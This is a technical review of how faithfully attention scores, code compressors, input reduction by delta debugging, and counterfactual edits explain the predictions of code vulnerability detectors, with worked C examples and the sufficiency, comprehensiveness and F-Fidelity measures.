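Source code contains many delimiters. If semicolons and braces acted as attention sinks in SparseCoder, they could survive pruning in many functions and displace more important code. A developer would probably ignore a surviving semicolon, but would not know which code was pruned in its place.

Saad and Sharma found sinks in CodeBERT, using 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets. The start and end tokens (CLS and the separator) received more attention on average than any type of code token. But when Saad and Sharma multiplied each attention weight by the length of the transformed vector, these two tokens contributed less than identifiers (the names of variables and functions) and less than what they call special symbols, which presumably include brackets and semicolons. The clearest sinks in CodeBERT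 therefore seem to be the added tokens rather than the punctuation. Such sinks do less harm to a display of retained tokens, because the added tokens are not part of the source code. However, the averages cover whole categories, so individual semicolons may still be sinks.

Attention sinks may also help explain why ALPINE performs well even though it removes the highest-scoring tokens. If many of those tokens passed little information to other tokens, removing them would have little effect on performance.

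### Tokens that count against the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a token pushed the model toward its prediction or away from it. For example, the repaired `strcpy` line copies the text only if `strlen(argv[1]) < sizeof(buffer)`. Suppose a detector gives this line a 70% chance of being vulnerable, and would give it 95% without the length check. The check is the strongest evidence against the warning. If the detector attends to `sizeof` for that reason, the display will keep `sizeof` next to `strcpy`, and a developer will read both as reasons for the warning.

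Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. For each input, they take the token x* with the largest weight, remove or mask it, and calculate the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction ŷ:

ΔC = f(x)ŷ − f(x without x*)ŷ

If ΔC is negative, the model is more confident without the token, so the token counted against the prediction. Liu and colleagues call it a faithfulness violation when an explanation presents such a token as support.

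They tested nine explanation methods on tasks with text and images. The table gives the share of inputs with a violation for raw attention and for three versions that combine attention with the gradient. The gradient estimates whether more attention on the token would raise or lower the output.

| Method | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
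| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Random guessing would get the direction wrong half the time. Raw attention does better, but partly because the evidence in an input usually favours the label the model chose. Violations became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to their text models, so raw attention may be less reliable in a 12-layer detector.

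Weighting attention by vector length, as Saad and Sharma do, does not solve this, because lengths are never negative either. The weighting can identify a semicolon that contributes nothing, but not a `sizeof` that makes the warning less likely. The version that Liu and colleagues tested was among the worst of the attention-based methods.

Liu and colleagues did not test code models, and vulnerability detectors could have more violations or fewer. If Al Atiiq and colleagues are right that some attention heads detect safety checks, high scores will often go to code that counts against a warning. Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest explaining a prediction by which heads responded and which did not. If a head that detects safety checks showed little activity, the explanation would be that the model did not detect the expected checks. Such an explanation would show whether the evidence counted for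 or against a warning, which a display of retained tokens does not. However, it requires knowing what each head does, and the evidence for the safety-detecting heads they report is mixed.

### What code models attend to

In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, Sharma and Fard (2022) trained a BERT model from scratch on Java and measured how much attention each kind of token received. Identifiers received 30% to 45% of the attention in the first 11 layers. In the last layer, separators such as `;` and `{` received the most. Data types received the least. This would be a problem in a vulnerability detector, which needs declarations such as `char buffer[10];` to recognise an overflow.

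The percentages are totals for each category, and Sharma and Fard note that identifiers and separators are also the most common tokens in code. If identifiers make up 40% of a function's tokens and receive 40% of the attention, the average identifier has only an average score. Pruning ranks tokens individually by score, so these totals do not show that it would favour identifiers.

Sharma and Fard also found that CLS and the separator received little attention, at most 10% compared with up to 60% in English. Saad and Sharma found the opposite in CodeBERT. The two models were trained differently, with CodeBERT learning from six programming languages and English descriptions, and the studies may also have averaged attention differently. A finding about one code model's attention may therefore not hold for another with almost the same design.

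Attention also depends on the task. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues studied CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also learns how data moves through a program. After correcting for the number of tokens of each kind, they found that the method's name received 39% to 54% of the attention when the models wrote documentation. When the models translated Java into C#, it received 21% to 23%, and type names received about as much. This makes sense, because a method's name is a good guide to its purpose, while a translator has to get the types right. But the study measured attention to the input from the part of the model that writes the output. SparseCoder has no such part, and its score comes from the input tokens' attention to each other.

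Attention between input tokens reflects the structure of code. Zhang, Li and Jin (2022), in *What does Transformer learn about source code?*, found that CodeBERT's early layers attend mostly to neighbouring tokens, while deeper layers connect related tokens that are far apart. They linked each token to others by the strongest attention between them. In 1,000 Python samples, they found 9 links between `def`, which starts a function, and `return`, which ends it with a result, before training the model further on Python, and 122 afterwards. The pruning score loses this information because it records how much attention `return` receives but not which tokens that attention comes from.

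Saad and Sharma found that including vector length can reveal more of this structure. They selected pairs of tokens with strong attention and counted how many have the same parent in the program's syntax tree. For the best head in layer 2, the share was 54.8% with raw weights and 83.4% with vector length included. In layer 12, it was 37.4% and 48.1%. Raw weights did slightly better in a few layers, including 3 and 7. These results suggest that vector length contains information that raw weights lack. They do not show that including it gives a better measure of influence, because a model can represent the syntax of a line without using that line to predict the label.

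Sharma and Fard come closer to testing usefulness. They trained a classifier to recognise pieces of code that do the same thing, using BERT's vectors without changing BERT. An attention-weighted average of the identifiers' vectors worked better than the CLS vector, and with CodeBERT it raised the F1 score from 0.63 to 0.76. So the identifiers' vectors contain information that a classifier can learn to use. But a detector that takes only the CLS vector as input may not use that information, however much attention the identifiers receive.

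### Twelve ways of computing attention

Explaining a prediction with attention also requires choosing which layers to include and how to combine them. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve methods on models that write Python from an English description. Six used attention weights from the first layer, the last layer or all layers, taken while the model either read the description or wrote the code. Four used gradients. The other two changed the description and measured the effect on the output.

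Two programmers marked the words they considered essential in 1,138 task descriptions, about 7 of 30 words on average. Kou and colleagues then measured how well each method's top words matched the marked ones. The table shows the average F1 scores for five models.

| Method | Top 5 words | Top 10 words |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with likely alternatives | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| Deleting words (SHAP) | 30.6% | 41.5% |
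| Gradients (four versions) | 37.5% to 38.3% | 46.0% to 47.9% |
| Attention weights (six versions) | 24.4% to 33.2% | 39.8% to 47.2% |

Picking five words at random would score roughly 20%, so attention weights do only a little better than chance on this measure. Individual results vary widely around the averages. For the model CodeParrot, the programmers had marked 60% of the top five words by last-layer attention. For GPT-J, first-layer attention scored 6.5%, well below the roughly 24% expected from random choice. A method that worked well on one model could therefore do worse than random choice on another.

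These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. GPT-4 solved the most tasks but matched the programmers least, and Kou and colleagues suggest that it may reason about them differently from people. All six models are several generations old, but the comparison still shows how much the highlighted words depend on the method. SparseCoder's display uses one combination of layers, heads and rows, which its designers chose for speed.

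Kou and colleagues also showed highlighted descriptions to 22 students, who preferred SHAP's highlights to those from a gradient method or attention weights. The students rated how well the highlights matched their own attention on a scale from 1 to 7, giving SHAP 5.13 and attention weights 3.62. Even after seeing the highlights, 14 of the 22 said they did not trust the model.

### From the average to a single function

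On average, the attention score is better than chance at identifying influential tokens, which is enough to keep a pruned model accurate. For a single function, the correlation of 0.65 in AutoFocus gives an idea of how reliable the ranking might be in a favourable case. If attention and influence both follow a bell curve with a correlation of ρ, the chance that the statement with more attention also has more influence is

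1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

For a correlation of 0.65, the statement that receives more attention is also the more influential one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For a program with a correlation of 0.39, the figure is about 63%. A developer who used attention to compare two statements would be misled in more than a quarter of cases, even when the network's attention feeds directly into the classifier.

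The figure for SparseCoder is unknown, because Yang and colleagues do not compare its scores with the effect of changing the code. It is probably lower, since SparseCoder adds up attention over 12 layers from positions that the classifier never reads, and the scores do not show whether a token is evidence for or against a flaw. A retained `strcpy` is a reasonable place to start looking, but its score is weak evidence that the model flagged the function because of it.

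## What can be learned by cutting code before the model reads it?

When someone deletes code before the first layer, the model must predict the label from the code that remains. The deleted code can then influence the label only through the choice of what to delete, as in the experiment with handwritten digits.

What we can learn from the remaining code depends on how the cuts were chosen. Compressors are designed to save computation, and they delete code without checking whether a particular prediction stays the same. Input reduction reruns the model after every cut to find the code needed for one prediction.

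### How compressors choose

Zhang and colleagues designed DietCode for code search, in which a model finds the function that matches an English description, and for summarizing code. They ran CodeBERT on more than 100,000 Java functions and averaged the attention each token received over all layers, heads and occurrences. The result is a dictionary with one score per token, where `boolean` ranks highest and `coverage` lowest. They also scored 21 types of statement, and method signatures, which state a method's name and inputs, scored highest.

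To shorten a function, DietCode selects the statements with the most attention that fit into slightly more than the target length. It then deletes the lowest-scoring tokens from the lowest-scoring statements until the function is short enough. In one example, a method that reads a file shrinks from 118 tokens to 77 and then to 60.

Zhang and colleagues measured search quality by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct result. MRR is 1 if the correct function always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When their pruning method cut inputs to 60% of their original length, CodeBERT's MRR on Java fell from 0.74 to 0.71. Deleting random tokens instead gave 0.68. On Python, the two methods gave almost the same MRR, 0.81 and 0.80.

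In *Natural Is the Best*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that which tokens to cut should depend on the code and not on a model's attention. They deleted one category of token at a time, retrained CodeBERT on the shortened code and measured how far its MRR fell.

| Deleted tokens | Share of all tokens | Fall in MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols, such as brackets and operators | 51% | 2.8% |
| Control structures, such as `if` and its condition | 12% | 3.8% |
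| Method calls | 37% | 8.2% |
| Variable names | 15% | 12.5% |
| Method signatures | 16% | 12.7% |
| Random tokens | 50% | 17.8% |

Their compressor, SlimCode, deletes tokens in a fixed order based on these results, removing most symbols early and the names in method signatures last. When half of the tokens were removed, CodeBERT reached an MRR of 0.719 with SlimCode and 0.651 with DietCode.

LeanCode, from some of the same researchers, returns to using attention. For classification, Wang and colleagues count only the attention that CLS pays to a token in the last layer. They also average a token's score separately for each type of statement, because the same word can receive much attention in a method signature and little in a condition. On code search, LeanCode outperformed DietCode by up to 60% and SlimCode by up to 16%.

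### What averaged attention leaves out

An average over a dataset describes a word's typical role, not its role in a particular function. DietCode gives `strcpy` the same score whether or not a length check comes before it. LeanCode would distinguish a `strcpy` in a condition from one in a plain call, but not a safe call from a dangerous one. Wang and colleagues say they do not use each function's own attention scores because computing them means running the model on the whole function, and by then the task is nearly finished.

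The averages also depend on the model. SlimCode compared the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens from CodeBERT and CodeT5 and found a rank correlation of only 0.43, although the two models are about equally good at code search. A developer who used these scores to judge what matters in code would get a different answer from each model.

Attention and the effect of deletion disagree most clearly on symbols. Zhang and colleagues noticed that CodeBERT pays considerable attention to `}` and `;`, yet deleting every symbol did the least damage in the SlimCode experiment. Symbols make up about half of the code and about half of the tokens that DietCode deletes, so DietCode's attention scores hardly separate them from other tokens.

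The deletion experiment has weaknesses as evidence about what a model uses. A retrained model can learn to work without brackets even if the original relied on them. GPT-4, which the researchers could not retrain, lost 8% of its precision on a sample of 400 search examples when they deleted the symbols. The input was also limited to 200 tokens, so deleting symbols from a long function made room for code that would otherwise have been cut off. This may be why CodeBERT did slightly better with 30% of the tokens deleted than with 20%.

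None of the three compressors was tested on vulnerability detection, which depends on different code. Zhang and colleagues found that `if` receives little attention, as do variable declarations in their example. A compressor that works well for search might therefore delete the declaration of `buffer` and a length check.

### Selecting lines for a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by running commands, reading their output and deciding what to do next. Most of the text it processes is code from files it has opened. In *SWE-Pruner*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that reading files and directories accounted for 76% of the tokens used by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

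A small separate model sits between the agent and the files. When the agent opens a file, it can add a question such as "How is authentication handled?" The small model scores each token for relevance to the question, averages the scores in each line and passes on only the lines whose average is above a threshold. It was trained on about 61,000 examples in which a larger language model had marked the lines to keep.

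SWE-Pruner reduced token use by 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 38% with GLM-4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. The agents solved seven more issues with Claude and six more with GLM than without pruning, which could easily be chance.

*SWE-Pruner Pro* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), released six months later, does not use the separate model. Since the agent has already processed the file, it trains a small added network to select lines using the agent's hidden vectors. In the best case, on questions about a code repository, this saved 39% of tokens. But with one model on SWE-Bench Verified, input tokens rose by 7% because the agent took more steps.

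A deleted line means something different in each version. SWE-Pruner removes lines before the agent receives them, although the agent can get the full file by reopening it without a question. SWE-Pruner Pro removes them one step later, after the agent has chosen its next action with the full output available. Only the steps after that action use the shortened version. A deleted line may therefore have determined an action that stays in the agent's history. The same thing happens when a pruned model removes `argv` after copying its content elsewhere.

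In both versions, the kept lines show what the selector chose and what the agent could still read, but not which lines the agent used. If the selector keeps 30 lines and the agent's repair depends on one of them, the selection doesn't identify which one.

SWE-Pruner Pro uses the agent's own vectors to choose which lines to keep, but its standard of relevance comes from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which marked the lines worth keeping. A simple classifier could predict those marks from the vectors of a model used as an agent. Given one line marked "keep" and one marked "delete", it ranked the "keep" line higher 83% of the time. The vectors therefore contain information about which lines Claude would keep, but finding out which lines the agent relied on would require removing some lines and running the agent again.

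### Delta debugging on four lines of C

Input reduction runs the model again after each cut. The usual method is delta debugging, which software developers first used to shrink the web pages that made the Mozilla browser crash. To apply it to a code model, researchers replace "the browser still crashes" with "the model still gives the same label". The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the program into n pieces, starting with n = 2.
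2. Test each piece alone. If one keeps the label, continue with that piece and set n back to 2.
3. Otherwise, test the program with one piece left out at a time. If one of these versions keeps the label, continue with it and lower n by 1.
4. If nothing keeps the label, double n. Stop when n is larger than the number of units left.

Take these lines from the body of a C program:

1. `char buffer[10];`
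2. `if (argc < 2) return 1;`
3. `strcpy(buffer, argv[1]);`
4. `printf("%s", buffer);`

Suppose a detector flags any program containing the word `strcpy`, and the reducer accepts only code that compiles. Lines 3 and 4 do not compile without line 1, which declares `buffer`.

| Pieces | Versions that fail | Version that keeps the label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lines 1 and 2 (not flagged); lines 3 and 4 (do not compile) | None |
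| 4 | Each line alone; lines 2, 3 and 4 (do not compile) | Lines 1, 3 and 4 |
| 3 | Each line alone; lines 3 and 4 (do not compile); lines 1 and 4 (not flagged) | Lines 1 and 3 |
| 2 | Line 1 (not flagged); line 3 (does not compile) | None, so the procedure stops |

The result is `char buffer[10];` followed by `strcpy(buffer, argv[1]);`. It is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any one remaining unit, here a line, would lose the label or break the program. The detector only matches a word, and the declaration remains because the code would not compile without it. But since the two lines contain the whole buffer overflow, a developer might wrongly conclude that the detector compares the length of the text with the size of the buffer.

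A reducer that can delete single tokens could shorten the two-line result to `strcpy;`, a legal C statement that does nothing and that this detector would flag. But delta debugging may never find it, because the two lines are also 1-minimal at the token level. Deleting any single token either breaks the code or removes the word `strcpy`. Whether delta debugging reaches the shorter version depends on where its earlier cuts fall.

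### Does the bug survive the cuts?

Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, used delta debugging to test vulnerability detectors. Their method, P2IM, takes each function that a detector correctly flags and deletes tokens as long as the detector keeps flagging it. The shortened code must compile and contain no new bug. Infer then checks whether the original bug remains, with a comparison of lines as a fallback.

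In one example, a function copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. P2IM deleted the copy statement and left an empty loop. The detector still labelled the function vulnerable, so the overflow was not necessary for that label.

Suneja and colleagues summarise the results with two measures:

recall = flagged vulnerable functions / all vulnerable functions

signal-aware recall = flagged vulnerable functions whose shortened code still contains the bug / all vulnerable functions

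They tested three kinds of neural network. The convolutional network treats code somewhat like an image, the recurrent network reads it token by token, and the graph network processes a graph of the program's structure. Two of the datasets, s-bAbI and Juliet, consist of artificial programs, and the third comes from real projects on GitHub.

| Dataset | Network | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|---|
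| s-bAbI | Convolutional | 95.4% | 58.4% |
| s-bAbI | Recurrent | 95.9% | 59.6% |
| s-bAbI | Graph | 99.7% | 62.7% |
| Juliet | Convolutional | 99.9% | 77.0% |
| Juliet | Recurrent | 98.6% | 76.0% |
| Juliet | Graph | 99.9% | 76.8% |
| GitHub | Convolutional | 54.9% | 46.2% |
| GitHub | Recurrent | 61.8% | 52.4% |
| GitHub | Graph | 69.8% | 60.8% |

In every combination, P2IM could shorten more than 85% of the flagged functions without changing the label. The average reduction was between 39% and 46%. On s-bAbI, almost four in ten correct warnings remained after the bug was gone. The three networks largely got the same artificial programs right despite their different designs, which suggests that they had picked up the same quirks of the data.

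The smaller drop on GitHub is not evidence that those detectors were better at recognizing bugs. Their accuracy was only 57% to 60%, little better than guessing, since the published figures imply that about half of the functions were vulnerable. Yet at least 84% of their correct warnings passed the test. A bug can survive reduction by chance because more than half of the code typically remains. The 12% or 13% of flagged GitHub functions that could not be shortened at all also still contain their bugs. Suneja and colleagues do not report how often a bug would survive if the reducer deleted the same amount of code without consulting the detector.

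They acknowledge that signal-aware recall is an upper limit, because a smaller program without the bug may exist that delta debugging did not find. The two-line `strcpy` result is an example. The test can show that a detector flagged code without the bug, but it can't rule out that a detector that passes only matched a word.

Suneja and colleagues left out the dataset that SparseCoder uses, because it does not record where the bugs are. They suggest that the tool that labelled a dataset could also check the shortened code. For SparseCoder, this would mean rerunning the three static analysers. But a detector that had learned to imitate the false alarms of Flawfinder, one of the three, could still pass this check.

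Adding shortened programs to the training data can also improve a detector. Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, labelling each program by whether it still contained the bug. This raised the models' signal awareness by up to 4.8 times, which suggests that training data is a large part of why signal awareness is low.

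### How little code a model needs

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, applied delta debugging to models with other tasks and did not require the shortened code to compile. One task was to guess a Java method's name from its body. A model called Code2Vec correctly named a method `onCreate`, which in Android apps sets up a screen. The method contained several clues, including a call that sets the screen's content. The reducer removed nearly all of them and ended with:

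`d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`

The remaining clue is a call to another method with the same name. Code2Vec still gave the right answer, with a score of 0.79. As the reducer deleted code, the score had fallen from 1.0 to 0.46 and then risen to 0.86, so the size of a drop doesn't reliably show how much a deleted piece mattered.

For the two naming models, Rabin and colleagues could delete 61% and 62% of the removable tokens on average. The other task was to find where a programmer had used the wrong variable. The reducer had to keep the variables, but it could delete 94% of the other tokens for a recurrent network and 89% for a transformer. Both models could usually find the mistake with almost no operators, keywords or brackets, so they did not need to track what the program computed.

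On average, 62.9% of the code could be removed without changing a correct prediction and 64.8% without changing an incorrect one, so a short remaining fragment is no reason to trust the model's answer.

For each program, Rabin and colleagues also compared the tokens the reducer kept with an equal number of the tokens that got the most attention. The overlap averaged 64% for Code2Vec, 73% for the other naming model, Code2Seq, and 86% for the transformer.

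These figures are less impressive than they look, because at least 38% of the tokens remained in the average naming example, and choosing tokens at random would give an overlap of roughly that size. For the transformer, the reducer could not delete variables, and a model that detects misused variables is likely to attend to them. Rabin and colleagues do not give a random baseline, and they describe Code2Vec's attention as poorly correlated with the tokens it needs.

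Reduction is also slow. For the naming models, the reducer tried about 350 versions of each method, of which only about 37 were valid Java. The same group later developed a syntax-guided reducer, which uses the language's grammar to avoid generating invalid code. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the original method would need more than 30,000 hours to process a million functions, or about two minutes per function. That is too slow for a compressor but acceptable for a developer who wants to examine one warning.

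### When a fragment misleads

A prediction can have more than one minimal program. Suppose a detector flags any code that contains `argc` or `strcpy`. Delta debugging would test lines 1 and 2 of the example first, find that they keep the label, and end with `if (argc < 2) return 1;`. A reducer that started with lines 3 and 4 and did not require the code to compile would end with the `strcpy` line. Either result is enough for the label, but it omits the other reason for it. Running the reducer several times with different starting cuts would help reveal both reasons.

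Fragments may also be unlike anything in the training data. If a detector labels strange code vulnerable, a reducer can delete almost everything and keep the label, and the few tokens left don't explain it. Requiring code to compile, as Suneja and colleagues do, excludes the worst cases, but it still allows code that few programmers would write, such as an empty loop. It also keeps code that isn't needed for the label, such as the declaration of `buffer`. A simple additional check is to run the detector on an empty function. If the detector labels that vulnerable, we can learn little from the reduced programs.

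High confidence does not solve the problem, because language models can stay confident when the remaining words make no sense to a person, as Feng and colleagues showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018). The `onCreate` fragment is a similar case in code.

After reduction, the model still outputs the same label, so the remaining fragment is enough to produce it. As with the model that counted 8s and 1s, this doesn't show that the model relied on that fragment when it read the full program.

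### The smallest change that flips the label

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the full program that flips the model's prediction. Cito and colleagues applied this idea to code in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021). Because the edited program stays close to the original, it is more likely than a fragment to resemble the training data.

Suneja and colleagues give two examples of such flips, although they use them to show that detectors are fragile. Their detector is a graph network with an F1 score of 99%. In one program, an `if` statement sets an index to 78, and the program then writes to that position in a 69-character array. Changing the condition from `if (b < a)` to `if (b)` doesn't change what the program does, but the detector's label changes from "buggy" to "non-buggy".

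The other program sets `a` to 93 and writes to position `a` of an array with 55 elements. Adding `a = 43;` after the write also flips the label, even though the overflow has already happened by then. The detector may be reacting to a number smaller than the array's length without taking the order of the statements into account. Reduction could not have revealed this, because it only deletes code. Adding code can also test whether the label depends on something missing, such as the length check that the `strcpy` program lacks.

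Someone still has to check whether an edit removes the bug, because a detector should change its label after a real repair.

Reduction and counterfactual edits can also lead to different conclusions about the same detector. The table compares two hypothetical detectors on a program that contains both words. The comparison does not take into account whether the fragments compile.

| The detector flags code that contains | Smallest fragment that keeps the label | Smallest edit that flips the label |
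|---|---|---|
| `argc` and `strcpy` | Both words | Change either word |
| `argc` or `strcpy` | Either word | Change both words |

A developer who sees only the fragment `strcpy` cannot tell whether `argc` would also have triggered the warning. If the developer instead knows only that renaming `strcpy` flips the label, the label might still depend on `argc` as well.

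## How can a retained-token display be tested for faithfulness?

Deletions and edits show what a detector depends on, so researchers can also use them to check a retained-token display. The basic test deletes either the tokens that the display keeps or all the others, runs the model again and measures how the prediction changes. Researchers first have to decide which model to test.

### Which model is being explained?

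A faithfulness test should run on the pruned model with pruning switched on, because that model produces the retained-token display. In Learned Token Pruning, the last round of training adjusts the model's weights to account for the missing tokens, so the pruned model may depend on different code from the unpruned one, even when both give the same label.

*Robin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the result of a faithfulness test can depend on which model receives the selected features. Li and colleagues trained a network to select the ten features that best explain a code classifier's prediction. One of the classifiers, DL-CAIS, identifies which of 204 programmers wrote a C++ program. When DL-CAIS received only the ten selected features, it repeated its original prediction for 13.73% of the test programs. A new model trained on only the selected features matched the original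 predictions 92.65% of the time. Randomly chosen features gave about 2% in both tests.

The ten features seem to contain enough information to identify the programmer, but DL-CAIS usually can't do so from them alone. The higher figure is for the new model. It may also be inflated, because Li and colleagues trained the selecting network together with models that predict from its selections. The choice of features could then reveal part of the answer, as in the experiment with handwritten digits.

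A model that prunes tokens will also prune the altered code used in a test. Under Kim and colleagues' formula, the average importance score is 0.001 in a function of 1,000 tokens. If only the 60 retained tokens go back into the model, the average rises to about 0.017, which is above every threshold in SparseCoder, so the model prunes the shortened input much less than the original. A tester should record which tokens survive each run, because a change in pruning can also change the prediction.

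### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The two standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven English datasets in which people marked the text that supports each answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted for the full input. Then

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(highlighted tokens alone)

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the highlighted tokens)

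A faithful display should have a low sufficiency score, meaning that the highlighted tokens alone nearly reproduce the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning that the model becomes much less confident without them. The two scores are easy to mix up. For example, *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses the standard formula for sufficiency but describes it as the effect of removing the highlighted tokens.

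Suppose a detector gives the following probabilities for one function. The numbers are invented, and each random set contains as many tokens as the display keeps.

| Code given to the detector | Probability of "vulnerable" |
|---|---|
| Full function | 0.92 |
| Retained tokens alone | 0.55 |
| Function without the retained tokens | 0.88 |
| Random set alone (average) | 0.50 |
| Function without the random set (average) | 0.86 |

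The display has a sufficiency score of 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. The random sets score 0.42 and 0.06. The display is slightly better than the random sets on sufficiency and slightly worse on comprehensiveness, so it is hardly better than pruning tokens at random.

When the detector sees only the retained tokens, its probability falls most of the way to 0.5, and random tokens do almost as well. Checking only the label would hide this. If the detector flags every function with a probability above 0.5, the retained tokens alone still produce the label "vulnerable", and a developer might conclude that they are sufficient.

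A comprehensiveness score can be low because the retained tokens don't matter or because the rest of the function contains a second reason for the same label. If a function calls `strcpy` twice and the display keeps only one call, deleting that call may barely change the probability, even though the model used both.

Both measures also depend on how much code the display keeps. A display that keeps every token has a perfect sufficiency score of 0, and its comprehensiveness is probably high too, because deleting those tokens leaves nothing. The random sets must therefore be the same size as the display. Flagged and unflagged functions also need separate averages. A detector will probably label most short fragments "not vulnerable", so almost any display of an unflagged function would seem sufficient.

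### How often is a highlight no better than chance?

DeYoung and colleagues compared several word-ranking methods against random rankings. They removed or kept the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results. For the random rankings, they also averaged the scores over ten runs. The table shows attention weights in a network that combines BERT with a recurrent layer and a single attention layer.

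| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: random | Sufficiency: attention | Sufficiency: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.487 |

Attention is clearly better than chance on film reviews. On FEVER, where the model checks claims against source texts, it is no better than chance, although the model performs well (an F1 score of 0.87). On e-SNLI, where the model decides how two sentences are logically related, attention has a worse sufficiency score than random tokens.

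LIME, which estimates each word's importance by removing words and observing the output, produces a better ranking for FEVER, scoring 0.212 on comprehensiveness and 0.014 on sufficiency. These measures may favour LIME because they also rely on deletion. Still, its result shows that the test can distinguish a useful ranking from a useless one on this dataset.

These averages describe whole datasets. To judge the display for one function, a researcher could draw 99 random sets of tokens and count how many score at least as well as the display. If 40 do, the display is unremarkable, but if only one does, luck is an unlikely explanation for the display's score.

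### What deletion does to code

The main weakness of both measures is that deletion creates inputs unlike the training data. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) call this the out-of-distribution problem in *F-Fidelity*. A model's output on such inputs is unreliable, so the probability may drop because the input is strange rather than because important information was lost. In their experiments, a standard deletion measure sometimes gave higher scores to random explanations than to ones that matched the known answer.

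The problem is worse in code than in English. If the display keeps only `strcpy`, `buffer` and the semicolon, the model's input becomes `strcpy buffer ;`, which is not valid C. SparseCoder was trained on functions from published software and a test suite, few if any of which look like this. The sufficiency score may therefore mainly reflect how the model handles invalid code.

Deletion also moves the remaining tokens closer together. In SparseCoder, most tokens can attend only to near neighbours, so deletion may let two tokens that were 300 positions apart attend to each other directly. Replacing each deleted token with a neutral mask token avoids this and keeps the function the same length, but it will hide any reliance the model has on length. Running the test both ways would show whether the result depends on this choice.

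### Retraining, random masking and valid edits

One remedy is to retrain the model on the altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), a method by Hooker and colleagues, removes the supposedly important parts from the training data, retrains the model and measures how far its accuracy falls. For a retained-token display, ROAR would delete the retained tokens from every training function and train a new detector on what is left.

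Zheng and colleagues describe two problems with ROAR. It needs a separate training run for each explanation method, and the pattern of removals can itself reveal the label. Suppose the display always keeps `strcpy` calls, and the test replaces them with mask tokens. The retrained detector could learn to flag functions that have a row of mask tokens where a call used to be. Its accuracy would then hardly fall, even if the original detector depended entirely on `strcpy`. More fundamentally, ROAR tests a new model, so it shows whether the remaining code still contains information about the label, but not whether the original detector used that information.

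Zheng and colleagues' method, F-Fidelity, briefly fine-tunes the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts removed. The explanation doesn't influence these removals, so the model can't learn to read a signal from which parts are missing. The same fine-tuned model can then test any number of explanation methods. In each test, F-Fidelity randomly removes some of the highlighted tokens, or some of the others, and never removes more of the input than it did during fine-tuning.

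This limit makes the test more reliable but also weaker. Suppose a function has 1,000 tokens, the display keeps 60 and the limit is 10% of the input. Removing half of the retained tokens deletes only 30. Removing half of the 940 struck-out tokens would delete 470, but the limit allows only 100, so the model still receives about 89% of the struck-out tokens. If the prediction doesn't change, this is much weaker evidence than a correct prediction from the retained tokens alone.

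Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by making good explanations worse in several steps, so they knew the correct ranking. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier measures did on images, time series and text, but they did not test it on code. The fine-tuned model still differs from the one in use, although a developer training a new detector could avoid this by including random removals from the start.

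With code, another remedy is to change the program but keep it valid. Instead of deleting `strcpy(buffer, argv[1]);`, a researcher can replace it with `puts(argv[1]);`, which prints the text without copying it. The program still compiles, and the model needs no further training. However, if `puts` is more common in safe functions, the probability may fall because `puts` was added rather than because `strcpy` was removed. Trying several replacements would reduce this problem. Some tokens are hard to test this way. For example, removing the declaration of `buffer` breaks every line that uses it.

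Valid edits are best for explaining a particular warning, because they test the detector that produced it on code it could plausibly receive. F-Fidelity is better for comparing explanation methods over a whole dataset. ROAR is useful for studying the data, but it is the weakest of the three at testing whether a display is faithful to an existing model.

### When the measures disagree

Two reasonable measures can rank the same displays in opposite orders. Suppose a detector gives a probability of 0.9 to code that contains both `strcpy` and `argv`, or both `memcpy` and `len`, and 0.1 to all other code. A function contains all four words. The table compares two displays that each keep two of these words.

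| Display keeps | Probability from these words alone | Probability without them | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` and `argv` | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| `strcpy` and `memcpy` | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The displays rank in opposite order on the two measures, and neither measure is wrong. The top display has a perfect sufficiency score because it shows one complete reason for the warning, but its comprehensiveness score is worse because it omits the other reason. The bottom display shows half of each reason, so it has a poor sufficiency score but the better comprehensiveness score.

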